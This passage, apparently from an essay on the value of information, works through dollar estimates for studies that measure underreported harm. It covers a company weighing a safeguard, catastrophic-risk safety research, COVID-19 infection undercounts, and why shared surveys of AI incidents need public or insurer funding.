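Most studies answer only part of the question. Contacting the businesses that didn't reply could reveal their loss rate but not how many losses all customers had overlooked. By the same calculation, this follow-up would be worth about $134,000, and an audit that revealed only the share of overlooked losses would be worth about $64,000. If each study cost $50,000 and the company could afford just one, it should contact the businesses. Spending the $50,000 directly on reducing harm would be better only if it prevented more than $134,000 of losses.

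The value of measuring harm more precisely depends as much on the safeguard's price as on the uncertainty, and it is highest when the decision is close. If the safeguard cost $700,000, the company would almost certainly be right to buy it, and knowing the exact harm would be worth only about $400.

Measuring harm also doesn't justify leaving people unprotected in the meantime. If contacting the businesses takes three months and the company can cancel the safeguard at any time, it should buy the safeguard now and review the decision when the results arrive. The information would then be worth about $100,000 in the first year, compared with about $60,000 if the company waited for the results before buying.

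The same reasoning applies to research on catastrophic risk, though the inputs are much less certain. Suppose a $1 billion safety programme is equally likely to do nothing or to lower the probability of extinction by one in a million. At Jones's discounted value of life, and counting only Americans, success would be worth about $2.3 billion. The expected benefit is about $1.16 billion, so the programme is only just worth its cost. A test that showed in advance whether the programme would work would save the $1 billion half of the time, so it would be worth up to $500 million.

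If the successful version lowered the risk by one in 10,000, it would be worth about $230 billion, but the test would still save at most $1 billion, and only half of the time. Delaying the programme to run the test could cost far more than that. It is therefore better to start very promising safety work at once and measure the results along the way.

Irons and Raftery (2021), in *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 infections from deaths, confirmed cases, tests, and random surveys*, combined other data with COVID-19 surveys in Indiana and Ohio that had tested people at random, so the survey results didn't depend on who asked for a test. They estimated that about 60% of American infections had gone unreported by March 2021, a bias factor of 2.5. The factor of 9 from April 2020 described a time when tests were scarce, and using it a year later would have greatly overestimated infections. A bias factor for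 AI incidents could become outdated in the same way.

A single company has too little reason to pay for such surveys. If a survey costs $300,000 and is worth $134,000 to each of ten companies, none of them would fund it alone, although together they would gain more than four times its cost. Governments or insurers could pay for the survey and publish the results.
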